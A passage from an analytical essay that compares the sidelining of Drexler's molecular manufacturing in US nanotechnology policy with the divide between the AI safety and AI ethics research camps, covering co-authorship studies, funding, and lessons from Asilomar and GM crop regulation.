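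The council neither endorsed Drexler nor ruled him out. In its closing paragraph, reproduced in the blog post *molecular manufacturing* (2010), it accepted that scientists could make theoretical calculations about such systems. But it said they could not reliably predict the range of reactions, error rate, speed or energy efficiency the systems would eventually achieve, and could not predict the best way to build them. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations, link them to abstract models and so guide the long-term vision.

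The council's report gave reason to doubt both men's certainty. Smalley, who had died in October 2005, had given reasons why assemblers would be hard to build, but the council did not call them impossible. Nor did it accept calculations as proof that Drexler's designs would work. Foresight took the report as support for experiments, but a funding official could equally read it as permission to wait for someone else to do them.

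The initiative's existing spending made the second reading easier. According to Foresight, none of the two dozen presentations at the initiative's 2003 conference discussed molecular manufacturing, and none of the initiative's billions of dollars went directly to that work. The New Atlantis, a journal sympathetic to Drexler, also complained that virtually all the federal money had gone to more mundane research. Both were arguing for a change in policy, but the law and the initiative's priorities were consistent with their description.

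### From runaway machines to toxic particles

Officials kept studying the risks of nanotechnology after they stopped discussing assemblers. In its report on the bill, the House Committee on Science (2003) asked for early research on the toxicity of nanomaterials, changes in the workforce, and the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Its members had practical reasons to start with toxicity, since companies already sold sunscreens containing nanoparticles and toxicologists could measure a particle's effects on cells or animals.

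Some of the results were unwelcome in the field. In 2004 the toxicologist Eva Oberdörster reported signs of brain damage in young fish exposed to buckyballs, the molecules Smalley had helped discover, although later researchers blamed much of the toxicity on a solvent used to prepare them. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues found that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused inflammation similar to that from asbestos. The initiative's spending on environmental, health and safety research rose from about $35 million in 2005 to about $90 million in 2010. Scientists who had rejected the dangers Drexler described were therefore willing to investigate whether their own products were harmful.

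The government also paid social scientists to study nanotechnology's effects on society, but Bennett and Sarewitz estimate that the National Science Foundation spent only about $10 million on this in the initiative's first four years, less than 0.4 per cent of the $2.7 billion that the government spent on nanotechnology. The Human Genome Project spent 5 per cent of its budget on its programme on ethical, legal and social questions. Few of the social scientists had shown any interest in nanotechnology before the funding appeared, so they had little influence on which questions came first.

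The 2003 law brought social research further into the programme by requiring each large nanotechnology research centre to study societal, ethical and environmental concerns and, as far as possible, to combine that work with laboratory research. Congressional staff saw this as common sense, because the genome project had kept its ethicists apart from its scientists and had given the ethicists' findings no clear route into decisions. Senate staff also pushed for a national centre on nanotechnology and society, partly because they thought the University of South Carolina, in the home state of their committee's senior Democrat, might win it.

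Working inside the programme gave social scientists access to laboratories and a chance to influence choices early, but it also made them dependent on the programme's success. One official volume from 2001 said their research would help society benefit from nanotechnology "sooner, better, and with greater confidence", while another chapter said it would help policymakers make "necessary course corrections". A scholar who concluded that the government should abandon a line of research would have served the second purpose but not the first. In 2005 the foundation gave the two largest grants for centres to the University of California, Santa Barbara, and to Arizona State University. Bennett and Sarewitz, who had argued for this kind of research, worked at Arizona State, so they too had something to gain from it.

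### Fear of a frightened public

Many insiders supported research on risk because they feared the public's reaction. The House committee quoted a 2002 review in which the National Academy of Sciences called much of the speculation about nanotechnology "wildly uninformed" and warned that speculation had already frightened the public to some extent. The committee expected careful study of the risks to improve public acceptance of nanotechnology products. The controversy over genetically modified crops was still recent, and scientists and officials worried that nanotechnology would face a similar one.

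The Dutch scholar Arie Rip, in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), called this attitude "nanophobia-phobia", the fear that the public had a phobia of nanotechnology. He described it as a folk theory, a belief that people in a field share and act on without much testing. One version held that public enthusiasm for a new technology could suddenly turn from "wow" to "yuck". Smalley's remarks about frightened children fit Rip's description, since Smalley based them on 30 prize-worthy essays.

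Surveys gave little sign of a public phobia of nanotechnology. When Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie questioned Americans in 2004, most had heard little or nothing about it. About 40 per cent expected its benefits to exceed its risks, and 22 per cent expected the opposite. Insiders still had some reason to fear that a phobia would develop, because opinions based on so little knowledge can change quickly.

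In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), Dan Kahan and colleagues tested what happens when people learn more about nanotechnology. They questioned more than 1,800 Americans and compared people with different values. "Hierarchical individualists" favour clear social ranks and little interference in private business, while "egalitarian communitarians" favour equality and collective responsibility. Some participants read only a short description of nanotechnology, and others also read two balanced paragraphs on its possible risks and benefits.

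| | Hierarchical individualists who thought benefits outweighed risks | Egalitarian communitarians who thought so |
|---|---|---|
| **Short description only** | 61% | 61% |
| **With balanced information** | 86% | 23% |

The same information moved the two groups in opposite directions. Kahan and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to accept claims about risk that fit their values. They also found that people who already knew about nanotechnology tended to like it, but mainly because people whose values inclined them to like it were more likely to have learned about it. Scientists who expected knowledge to produce support may therefore have reversed cause and effect.

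The experiment measured reactions to a single reading of a short text, and nanotechnology never became a major partisan issue in the United States. Even so, the experiment weakens the case for expelling Drexler to keep the public calm, because people could divide over nanotechnology after reading a balanced account, whether or not they had heard of gray goo.

### Two expectations about research

The nanotechnology dispute suggests two things to look for when one group pushes another out of a field, in AI or elsewhere.

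**An expelled group goes without official research support.** Drexler's supporters failed to get their feasibility study, and molecular manufacturing stayed outside the initiative's priorities even though the National Research Council had not ruled it out. It may be too strong to say they lost support, because the initiative had never funded their work directly and many scientists sincerely thought it would fail. Ideas can also outlast the expulsion of the people who proposed them. In 2008 a British research council funded experiments on mechanical chemistry by Philip Moriarty, a physicist who had publicly criticised Drexler. It is therefore easier to predict that an expelled group will be excluded from official funding than that its ideas will disappear.

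**The field keeps a narrower risk agenda that its own members can study.** Toxicologists had methods, samples and journals, but nobody could experiment on an assembler because none existed. Their work protected workers and consumers from products already on sale, which a programme devoted to gray goo would not have done. But few people in the field had the job of checking whether the experts were right to dismiss the larger danger. The agenda might have narrowed even if Smalley had never attacked Drexler, because funders prefer questions that researchers can answer. Separating the two causes would require finding a risk that is hard to study but has no unpopular advocates, and seeing whether it receives more money.

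## Effects on AI research agendas

The expulsion of molecular manufacturing from nanotechnology affected both the field's budget and the risks its researchers studied. Before looking for similar effects in AI, it helps to check whether the safety and ethics camps work apart and whether hostility is the reason. Differences in training, conferences and employers also keep researchers apart.

### Who writes papers with whom

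Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 venues. Nine cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics, fairness, or secure and trustworthy systems. Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias", and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword.

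The keywords also matched many irrelevant papers. In a test on papers sorted by hand, the false positive rate was 41.3 per cent for the safety list and 56 per cent for the ethics list. So a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, used titles and abstracts to select only papers mainly about one of the two fields. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Papers that matched only safety keywords made up 44.6 per cent of the total, those that matched only ethics keywords made up 45.9 per cent, and the remaining 9.5 per cent were mixed. The yearly total grew from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. These figures provide no evidence that safety research pushed ethics research out of the main conferences, but they exclude the preprints and blog posts where much safety work appears.

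Roytburg and Miller then built a co-authorship network, with a tie between any two people who had written a paper together. They dropped authors with only one paper and labelled the remaining 4,564 by the keywords in all their papers. Their main measure was *homophily*, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. They found that 83.1 per cent of ties joined two authors from the same field.

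Chance alone would put about 50 per cent of ties within a field, given the number of authors in each. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two kinds of random network, or "null models". One kept the ties but shuffled the field labels among the authors, and the other kept each author's number of ties but changed whom the ties led to. They ran each version 1,000 times, and the real network's homophily was significantly higher than in either (p well below 0.01). The separation is therefore real, at least among the authors the figure covers.

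Roytburg and Miller's figure for collaboration within fields seems to cover only authors who have stayed in either safety or ethics, not "all collaborations", four-fifths of which they say stay within one field. Those authors are fewer than half of the total. Of the 4,564 authors, 27 per cent were pure safety, 22 per cent pure ethics and 51 per cent mixed. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' ties were to other safety authors, and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' ties were to other ethics authors. For every tie between the fields, those percentages imply 2.77 ties within safety and 2.14 within ethics. Ties within a field are therefore 4.91 out of every 5.91, or 83.1 per cent, which leaves no room for ties to mixed authors.

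The 51 per cent figure is also uncertain and probably too high as a measure of people who cross between the camps. "Explainability", "testing" and "validation" were all on the safety list, so someone who had only studied biased hiring software could count as a mixed author by validating a test for bias. People who write more papers also have more chances to match a word from each list.

Roytburg and Miller's other main finding is that the links between the fields depend on a few people. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between safety authors and ethics authors. (Their abstract says 5 per cent of papers, but the results count authors.) But the figure was still 86.4 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, and 77 per cent when they rewired the ties. Most co-authorship networks depend on a few prolific people, whatever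 the subject. Roytburg and Miller also stress that after they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1 per cent no longer lay on any of these chains, but the same thing happened in both random networks.

The divide looks even smaller when measured by the distances between authors. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random. They connected 23.6 per cent of pairs within safety, but only 15 per cent within ethics, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Part of the apparent gap between the camps may be due to loose connections within the ethics camp, which draws on law and social science as well as computing.

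### What the papers discuss

Co-authorship is an unreliable sign of whether researchers engage with one another's work, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the contents of papers. The latest version of their study covers 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and sorts them into the four modes of engagement they had proposed. An OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, read the 3,536 papers whose full text was available. It gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how closely the paper engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Scores below 3 counted as low.

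| Mode | Engagement with the other field | Combination of ideas | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disengagement** | Low | Low | 95.97% | 94.81% |
| **Compartmentalised coexistence** | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| **Critical bridging** | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| **Radical confrontation** | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Overall, 95.4 per cent of papers fell into the disengagement category. Confrontation was very rare in both fields, with 26 confrontational papers from ethics and 6 from safety. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational.

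"Confrontation" is a strong word for some of these papers. One argues that fears of losing control assume AI works better than it often does. This is a claim about evidence, and it would get the same scores whether it was worded politely or as an insult. The difference between the fields may also reflect their methods, since criticising institutions is normal in the social study of technology but has little place in a paper about a training algorithm. On the other hand, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not count social media or forums such as LessWrong, where people are ruder than in conference papers.

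The model's scores are not very reliable. To check them, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 that it had called disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination. Where their scores differed from the model's, they then read its reasons and changed their scores if convinced. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these later figures are weaker evidence because the revised scores were not independent of the model's.

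The finding that few papers engage closely with the other field would hold even if the model had misclassified many papers, but the comparisons among the rare modes might not. If only 3 per cent of the papers it classified as disengaged were misclassified, correcting them would add about 100 papers to a total of 163.

The two fields nevertheless study many of the same problems. Researchers in both try to explain why AI systems give the answers they do, although ethics researchers tend to ask whether someone denied a loan gets a usable explanation, while safety researchers look inside the model for ways to monitor and control it. Both groups complain that benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to. Both also study weak international rules, secrecy about training data, systems that fail when conditions change, and people who trick chatbots into breaking their own rules. Their methods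 overlap most in work on learning human values and preferences and getting AI to follow them.

Papers that engage with the other field mostly discuss values and governance, and the camps seldom build anything together. About 31 per cent of both bridging and confrontational papers discussed moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged ones. None of the 59 bridging or 32 confrontational papers worked on making models robust against attack, compared with about 20 per cent of disengaged papers. Papers in all three rare modes mentioned discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers did but were less likely to offer a method for reducing it, though the individual differences were not statistically significant.

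When teams work separately on different AI harms, a safeguard designed by one team can undo another's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic speech by language models have biased the models against marginalised groups. A researcher who measures only toxicity or only bias will miss the conflict.

### Refusal or ordinary specialisation

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as "deliberate refusal" to deal with the tensions between AI ethics and AI safety, but the scores do not show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper counts as disengaged if it never mentions the other field or mentions it only in passing. An engineer's paper on testing a driverless car's cameras in fog would therefore count as disengaged from AI ethics simply because it is about a different subject. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never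 referred to the other field.

It would help to compare the 95.4 per cent figure with the equivalent for two neighbouring fields that have no quarrel, such as speech recognition and computer vision. If researchers in those fields ignored each other's work just as often, the figure would be evidence of ordinary specialisation. It would also help to know whether the two camps ignored each other's work more often after the exchange over the pause letter in March 2023.

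Judging by researchers' own accounts, hostility is mostly not what separates the camps. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 to learn why so few in either field study people directly, for example through interviews or experiments. Researchers with a technical background collaborated across disciplines less than those who studied governance or AI's place in society. From what interviewees said about the divide between the camps, Bo and colleagues concluded that the barrier was a lack of access to knowledge and people rather than disagreement about what matters. One philosopher found it hard even to locate experts on how people use AI.

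Time and money also limit research with people. The respondents rated lack of time as the greatest obstacle, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. One interviewee said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another abandoned a planned $300,000 study of AI users' brains after losing a grant.

A few accounts describe disdain for certain kinds of research. A doctoral student wanted to study AI's effects on society, but their supervisor cared only about better benchmark scores and AGI. A theoretical researcher avoided studies with human participants because colleagues would assume she was doing "'woman' research". This is boundary-work within a single laboratory, and it affects what junior researchers dare to study. But the contempt is for a method, so it could also occur between two members of the same camp.

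Bo and colleagues recruited most of their participants through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together, so people who wanted to avoid the other camp had probably stayed away. The best reading of all three studies is that the camps work largely apart and that training, methods and money explain much of this separation. Hostility may discourage some people from crossing over, but nobody has measured how many.

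### Who pays for the research

The safety camp has far more philanthropic money. Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year, having committed $352 million in August alone. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

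The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list compiled on the Effective Altruism Forum in mid-2026, gives rough estimates for 11 funders. The estimates add up to about $550 million in 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion in 2026, with some money counted twice.

The main new fund for the ethics camp's concerns is Humanity AI. Ten foundations launched it in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026, and the money also has to cover education, the arts and jobs. In May 2026 Humanity AI announced its first pooled grants, worth more than $18 million. They included $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute and DAIR, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than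 $18 Million in New Grants*. By contrast, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that a single safety research group secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025.

These totals overstate the difference in research capacity, because many ethics researchers are paid by universities and donor lists omit their salaries. They also don't show that the money for safety research would otherwise have gone to ethics research. Humanity AI's money comes from older foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, and there is little reason to think that Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, would have funded DAIR if he had never heard of existential risk.

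Governments have paid for both kinds of research, often with a partner that had its own interests. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation and Amazon agreed to spend up to $10 million each on fairness in AI. In 2023 the foundation announced $10.9 million for research on safe learning systems, in a programme it ran with Open Philanthropy. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has awarded 60 grants through its £27 million Alignment Project, whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business.

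Companies spend much more than governments on AI research in general. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same work observes that corporate AI safety research focuses more on alignment and pre-release testing than on problems that appear after release, such as bias. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by the largest technology companies are cited more but are also more insular. If so, the companies' priorities influence research well beyond the work of their own staff.

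A company has reasons to prefer testing a model before release over studying whom it has harmed afterward. Its engineers already have access to the model, and the test results help them improve the product. A study of harm requires access to customers, takes longer and may be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

AI companies will also provide much of the next round of safety funding. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* describes the 2026 plans of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. These cover Alzheimer's disease and jobs as well as safety, for which OpenAI promises to fund independent testing, industry standards and basic research. Pillai reports in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* that in October 2026 Anthropic pledged 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $48 billion, to a public benefit fund. Nobody yet knows how much of that will go to research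 on AI's risks, or which risks the research will cover.

### When a funder's label changes the work

Funders can also change what researchers study by deciding what to call it. In 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, to set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after first speaking with him. The grant will probably move some people out of pure mathematics, but it is too early to tell whether they will do research that nobody else would have done.

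Removing a label can steer researchers away from a topic. When NIST dropped "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from its research partners in 2025, it gave them a reason to work on something else. The British institute likewise left out bias when it replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. Yet the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists "security" among the fund's five priorities, and gives automated decisions about credit and lending as an example. Because funders define the word differently, a researcher who studies biased lending could call the work "security" in an application to an American foundation, but the same label would not help at the British institute.

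The MacArthur Foundation also gave the AI Now Institute $2 million for its work on national security and AI, according to the foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*. AI Now, which belongs to the ethics camp, was already working on the subject, so the grant expanded an existing part of its agenda.

Researchers can also relabel their work without changing it. The doctoral student whose supervisor cared about benchmarks told Bo and colleagues of a plan to "shoehorn in" the important questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee suggested changing the vocabulary of research on AI's users to appeal more to the safety camp. Chemists did much the same when they added "nano" to their titles. Grant totals and keyword counts therefore tend to overstate how far funding has changed what researchers do.

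### Joining the fields or keeping them apart

The most visible attempt to join the fields is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which held its second conference in 2026. Roytburg and Miller, who presented their study there, praised the association for bringing the camps together but noted that its call for papers still put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Some experts interviewed by Bo and colleagues were less impressed. One said that "the safety groups have money and presence" at IASEAI, and another said that attempts to connect the camps "didn't quite work this year".

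Roytburg and Miller suggest that conferences hold some sessions that accept only papers written jointly by technical researchers and social scientists, with reviewers from both sides. They also suggest benchmarks that require a model to resist misuse and treat groups fairly at the same time, which would expose any trade-off between the two. The two camps could also borrow each other's methods. Safety researchers' techniques for looking inside models could help auditors find the source of a bias, and the ethics camp's experience of consulting the public could help safety researchers decide whose values an AI system should follow.

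More modestly, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for working together on particular problems and take no position on whether the communities should merge. The problems they list include what a test can establish about a model, which safeguards interfere with each other, and whether many AI systems that are safe individually remain safe together. They found only six papers that brought the fields together on the last of these. The list is useful because people can work on any of these problems without agreeing about the chance of extinction.

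There are good arguments for staying apart:

- **Independent lines of inquiry:** two communities with different assumptions are less likely to make the same mistake. A forced synthesis could lose that advantage.
- **Real conflicts:** some proposals cannot be combined. A safety researcher may want to restrict the release of a powerful model to prevent misuse, while an ethics researcher may want it open so that a few companies don't control it.
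- **Cover:** a company or a field can adopt the other side's language without changing what it does. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which researchers add a token study of people to make their results look valid.

The gap in funding weakens the ethics camp's position in joint work. If one partner has ten times as much to spend, it will usually choose the project, and the other may contribute little more than a paragraph on fairness. The poorer partner is safer when it controls its own share of the money and can publish results the richer partner dislikes.

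The researchers who recommend bridging the camps have an interest in doing so. Roytburg and Miller made their case to an association founded to promote bridging, and Kasirzadeh, who also holds a university post, works at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from a quieter dispute. These interests don't affect their counts, but they are reasons to take the arguments for separation seriously.

### The expectations from nanotechnology

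Critics may have tried to expel the safety camp by calling it a cult, a hoax and a marketing department, but so far they have not succeeded. Drexler's expulsion suggested that an expelled group goes without official research support, whereas the British government pays for alignment research, and philanthropic support has grown several times over since 2024.

The expectation fits the ethics camp better. Research on bias lost official support in both the United States and Britain in 2025, although nobody had shown that the problem had gone. Politicians withdrew that support as part of a wider turn against what they considered ideological, whereas chemists and business lobbyists had pushed Drexler out. Some people in the safety camp had belittled bias research, but there is no good evidence that they caused the decision.

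The case of nanotechnology also suggests that a field narrows its risk agenda to what its own members can study. Nanotechnologists studied existing harms and dropped the speculative ones. The agenda has narrowed similarly in AI, but researchers at AI companies have kept studying the speculative danger of losing control and given less attention to existing harms.

In both cases, the research agenda follows what researchers can easily test, and it would do so even if the two camps were on excellent terms. Unlike Drexler's assembler, a language model exists, so anyone with a computer can experiment on it and look for early signs of deception or disobedience. It is much harder to find out what a hiring program has done to applicants over five years.

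The comparison with nanotechnology fails most clearly on where people work. Drexler and his supporters were outside both the laboratories and the federal programme that funded them, so their opponents could simply keep them out. Much of the AI safety camp, including Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, works inside the leading AI companies. A hostile government can cut its own grants, but it cannot easily stop a company from studying its own models. No single programme controls AI research the way the National Nanotechnology Initiative dominated public spending on nanotechnology. Foresight Institute, an old ally of Drexler's, now offers grants, offices and computing power to AI safety researchers in San Francisco and Berlin through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*.

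This position protects the safety camp from expulsion, but it leaves some of the camp's funding dependent on the fortunes of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the camp's next wave of funding depended on AI companies selling shares to the public. The grantmaker Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked others in the field how likely the leading companies were to lose most of their value within two years, and what would happen to safety research if they did. He suspected that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the camp's main donors, had much of their wealth tied up in AI.

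A crash is not the only problem. Like the social scientists in the nanotechnology programme, safety researchers paid by AI companies, or by donors who own shares in them, may find it awkward to conclude that a line of research should end. Coxon still reached that conclusion, but he resigned before announcing it.

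## Genetically modified crops: how the framing of risk shaped regulation

The nanotechnology dispute was mainly about which research the US government would fund. In the longer dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops, governments had to decide which questions about a plant needed answers before farmers could grow it, and whose answers to accept. The United States and the European Union wrote very different laws for much the same plants.

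### Asilomar, 1975

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, and Berg dropped the plan after other biologists objected. In July 1974 he and several colleagues called for a voluntary pause on two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), one kind gave bacteria new forms of resistance, and the other linked DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can move between bacteria. In February 1975, biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause.

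The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA had 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). The organisers invited people who did recombinant DNA research or planned to, and experts who could help judge its hazards. Science for the People, a left-wing group, sent an open letter arguing that biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own and that the public had to take part. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that the conference never formally discussed the letter. None of the group's members attended. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) quotes one of them as saying later that "one left guy" among 150 people would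 have been "a set-up".

The conference concentrated on how to keep altered microbes inside the laboratory. In his opening remarks, the biologist David Baltimore called biological warfare a very serious issue but said the meeting was not designed to deal with it. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military uses, but the organisers left this out. It is less clear whether ethics was also excluded. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha write in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015) that the agenda explicitly excluded it, yet the organisers' report lists "ethical and legal concerns" among five subjects. In practice, lawyers filled that session. They told the scientists that the public would insist on a say, and alarmed them with talk of negligence suits.

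Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) mentioned agriculture only in passing in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, warning that large-scale use in industry, medicine and farming might cause serious problems "in the longer term". Their rules were for laboratories, and matched each type of experiment to one of four levels of containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms with air locks and showers. They judged a few experiments too dangerous to do for the time being. Only four or five people voted against the statement, and the next day a committee of the US National Institutes of Health adopted it as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

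Asilomar handled the question of safety well. Scientists relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated, and by 1995 they had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. The consensus at a reunion of the meeting's leaders 25 years later was that Asilomar had succeeded only because the organisers had deliberately limited the discussion to safety, according to the convener's account in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015).

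Jasanoff and her co-authors think this narrowing was the mistake. The conference left out the release of modified organisms into fields, patents, and the effects on farmers and consumers, and they interpret the later fight over GM crops as citizens reopening those questions. They quote Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The organisers had good reason to leave out the question of who should own seeds, though, because a four-day meeting of molecular biologists was poorly suited to settling it. The omission mattered later, when officials had to decide whether anyone else could raise the subject.

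### Products in the United States, process in Europe

In 1986 the Reagan administration published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It held that genetic engineering was not dangerous in itself, so Congress did not need to pass a new law. Existing agencies would use existing statutes to judge the products, regardless of how they were made. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate food, the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture anything that might be a plant pest.

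Regulators then needed a way to tell whether a new food was unusual. In 1993 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, proposed *substantial equivalence*, in which an assessor compares the GM plant with a conventional counterpart that people have long eaten safely, measuring nutrients, natural toxins and possible allergens. If the two match, the assessor can treat the new food as equally safe. If they differ only in, say, one added protein, the assessor tests that protein.

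In *Nature* in 1999, Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer called substantial equivalence pseudo-scientific because nobody had specified how large a difference would make two foods non-equivalent. They argued that it gave companies an excuse to avoid toxicological tests. Defenders replied that comparing a modified food with its conventional counterpart is only the start of an assessment, and that testing whole foods on animals is an insensitive method, since a rat can eat only so much maize before the diet itself makes it ill. The defenders have the stronger argument about method, but Millstone and his colleagues were right that somebody has to choose the threshold, and that the choice is partly a judgment about acceptable risk.

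The European Community took the opposite starting point in its 1990 directive on releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs). The directive defined a GMO by how it was made, as an organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Every GMO needed approval before release. The EU's 2001 directive kept that definition, and two regulations in 2003 added requirements to label GM food and trace it along the supply chain.

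Jasanoff's *Designs on Nature* (2005) compares the United States, Britain and Germany. American officials, she argues, saw biotechnology as a source of *products* that companies would test and people could dispute in court. British officials saw a new *process* whose effects nobody could fully predict, which justified caution from the start. In Germany, where memories of Nazi eugenics affected the debate, biotechnology looked like a *programme* that joined the state to science and industry, and parliament had to set its limits. She attributes the differences to what she calls civic epistemologies, the ways a country's people habitually test knowledge claims before relying on them in public decisions. Americans tend to trust numbers that have withstood adversarial challenge, while the British rely more on experienced people with a record of public service, and Germans on committees that represent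 all the relevant interests.

*The Politics of Precaution* (2012), by the political scientist David Vogel, offers a serious alternative to her account. Vogel points out that American rules on health and the environment were often stricter than European ones until about 1990, after which the positions reversed. Deep national habits cannot easily explain a reversal within a decade. Vogel explains it by public pressure and by which politicians responded to it. In March 1996 British ministers admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. The first large shipments of American GM soya reached Europe that autumn, when the public had little trust in official assurances about food.

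Neither system regulated purely by product or purely by method. The US Department of Agriculture could regulate most early GM plants only because their makers had used genetic material from plant pests, so its authority depended on the method. In 2016 it decided that it had no power to regulate a mushroom gene-edited to resist browning, because the editing had left no pest DNA behind.

### Pusztai and Séralini

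Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, studied potatoes modified with a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that protects plants against insects. In August 1998, he said on British television that rats fed these potatoes had grown poorly and shown weakened immunity. He added that it was "very, very unfair to use our fellow citizens as guinea pigs". Within days, the institute suspended him and stopped him from speaking to the press. It did not renew his contract.

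A Royal Society review in June 1999 found the work flawed in design, execution and analysis, but *The Lancet* published part of it that October. Pusztai and Stanley Ewen had fed groups of six rats for ten days on GM potatoes, ordinary potatoes, or ordinary potatoes with the lectin added. They reported a thicker stomach lining in the rats that ate GM potatoes, and other changes in the gut that they thought the lectin alone could not explain. Critics said that groups of six rats were too small, that a potato diet is short of protein, and that differences in composition between the GM and ordinary potatoes could have caused the changes, regardless of the inserted gene's effects.

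Campaigners presented Pusztai as a whistle-blower silenced by the establishment, while many scientists criticised him for going on television before his data were ready. Both accounts were partly true. The institute's treatment of him gave campaigners an argument that did not depend on his rat data and has outlasted it. In 2026 GMWatch, the campaign site that published *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, still offered recordings of an interview with him.

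The French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues published a much larger study in *Food and Chemical Toxicology* in September 2012. They divided 200 rats into single-sex groups of ten and followed them for two years. Some groups ate Monsanto's NK603 maize, which tolerates the weedkiller Roundup, some ate the same maize from fields sprayed with Roundup, some drank water containing Roundup, and some had neither the maize nor Roundup. They reported earlier deaths and more tumours in the treated rats, and printed photographs of rats with very large growths.

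Critics noted that the study used Sprague-Dawley rats, which often develop tumours in old age on any diet. Each sex had a single control group of ten, whereas the OECD's guideline for cancer studies is at least 50 animals of each sex in every group. The harm also did not consistently rise with the dose. The European Food Safety Authority judged the study inadequate. In November 2013 the journal retracted it because the results were inconclusive, though it said there was no sign of fraud. A later EU-funded project repeated the two-year test of NK603 with 50 rats of each sex in every group and found no harm from the maize.

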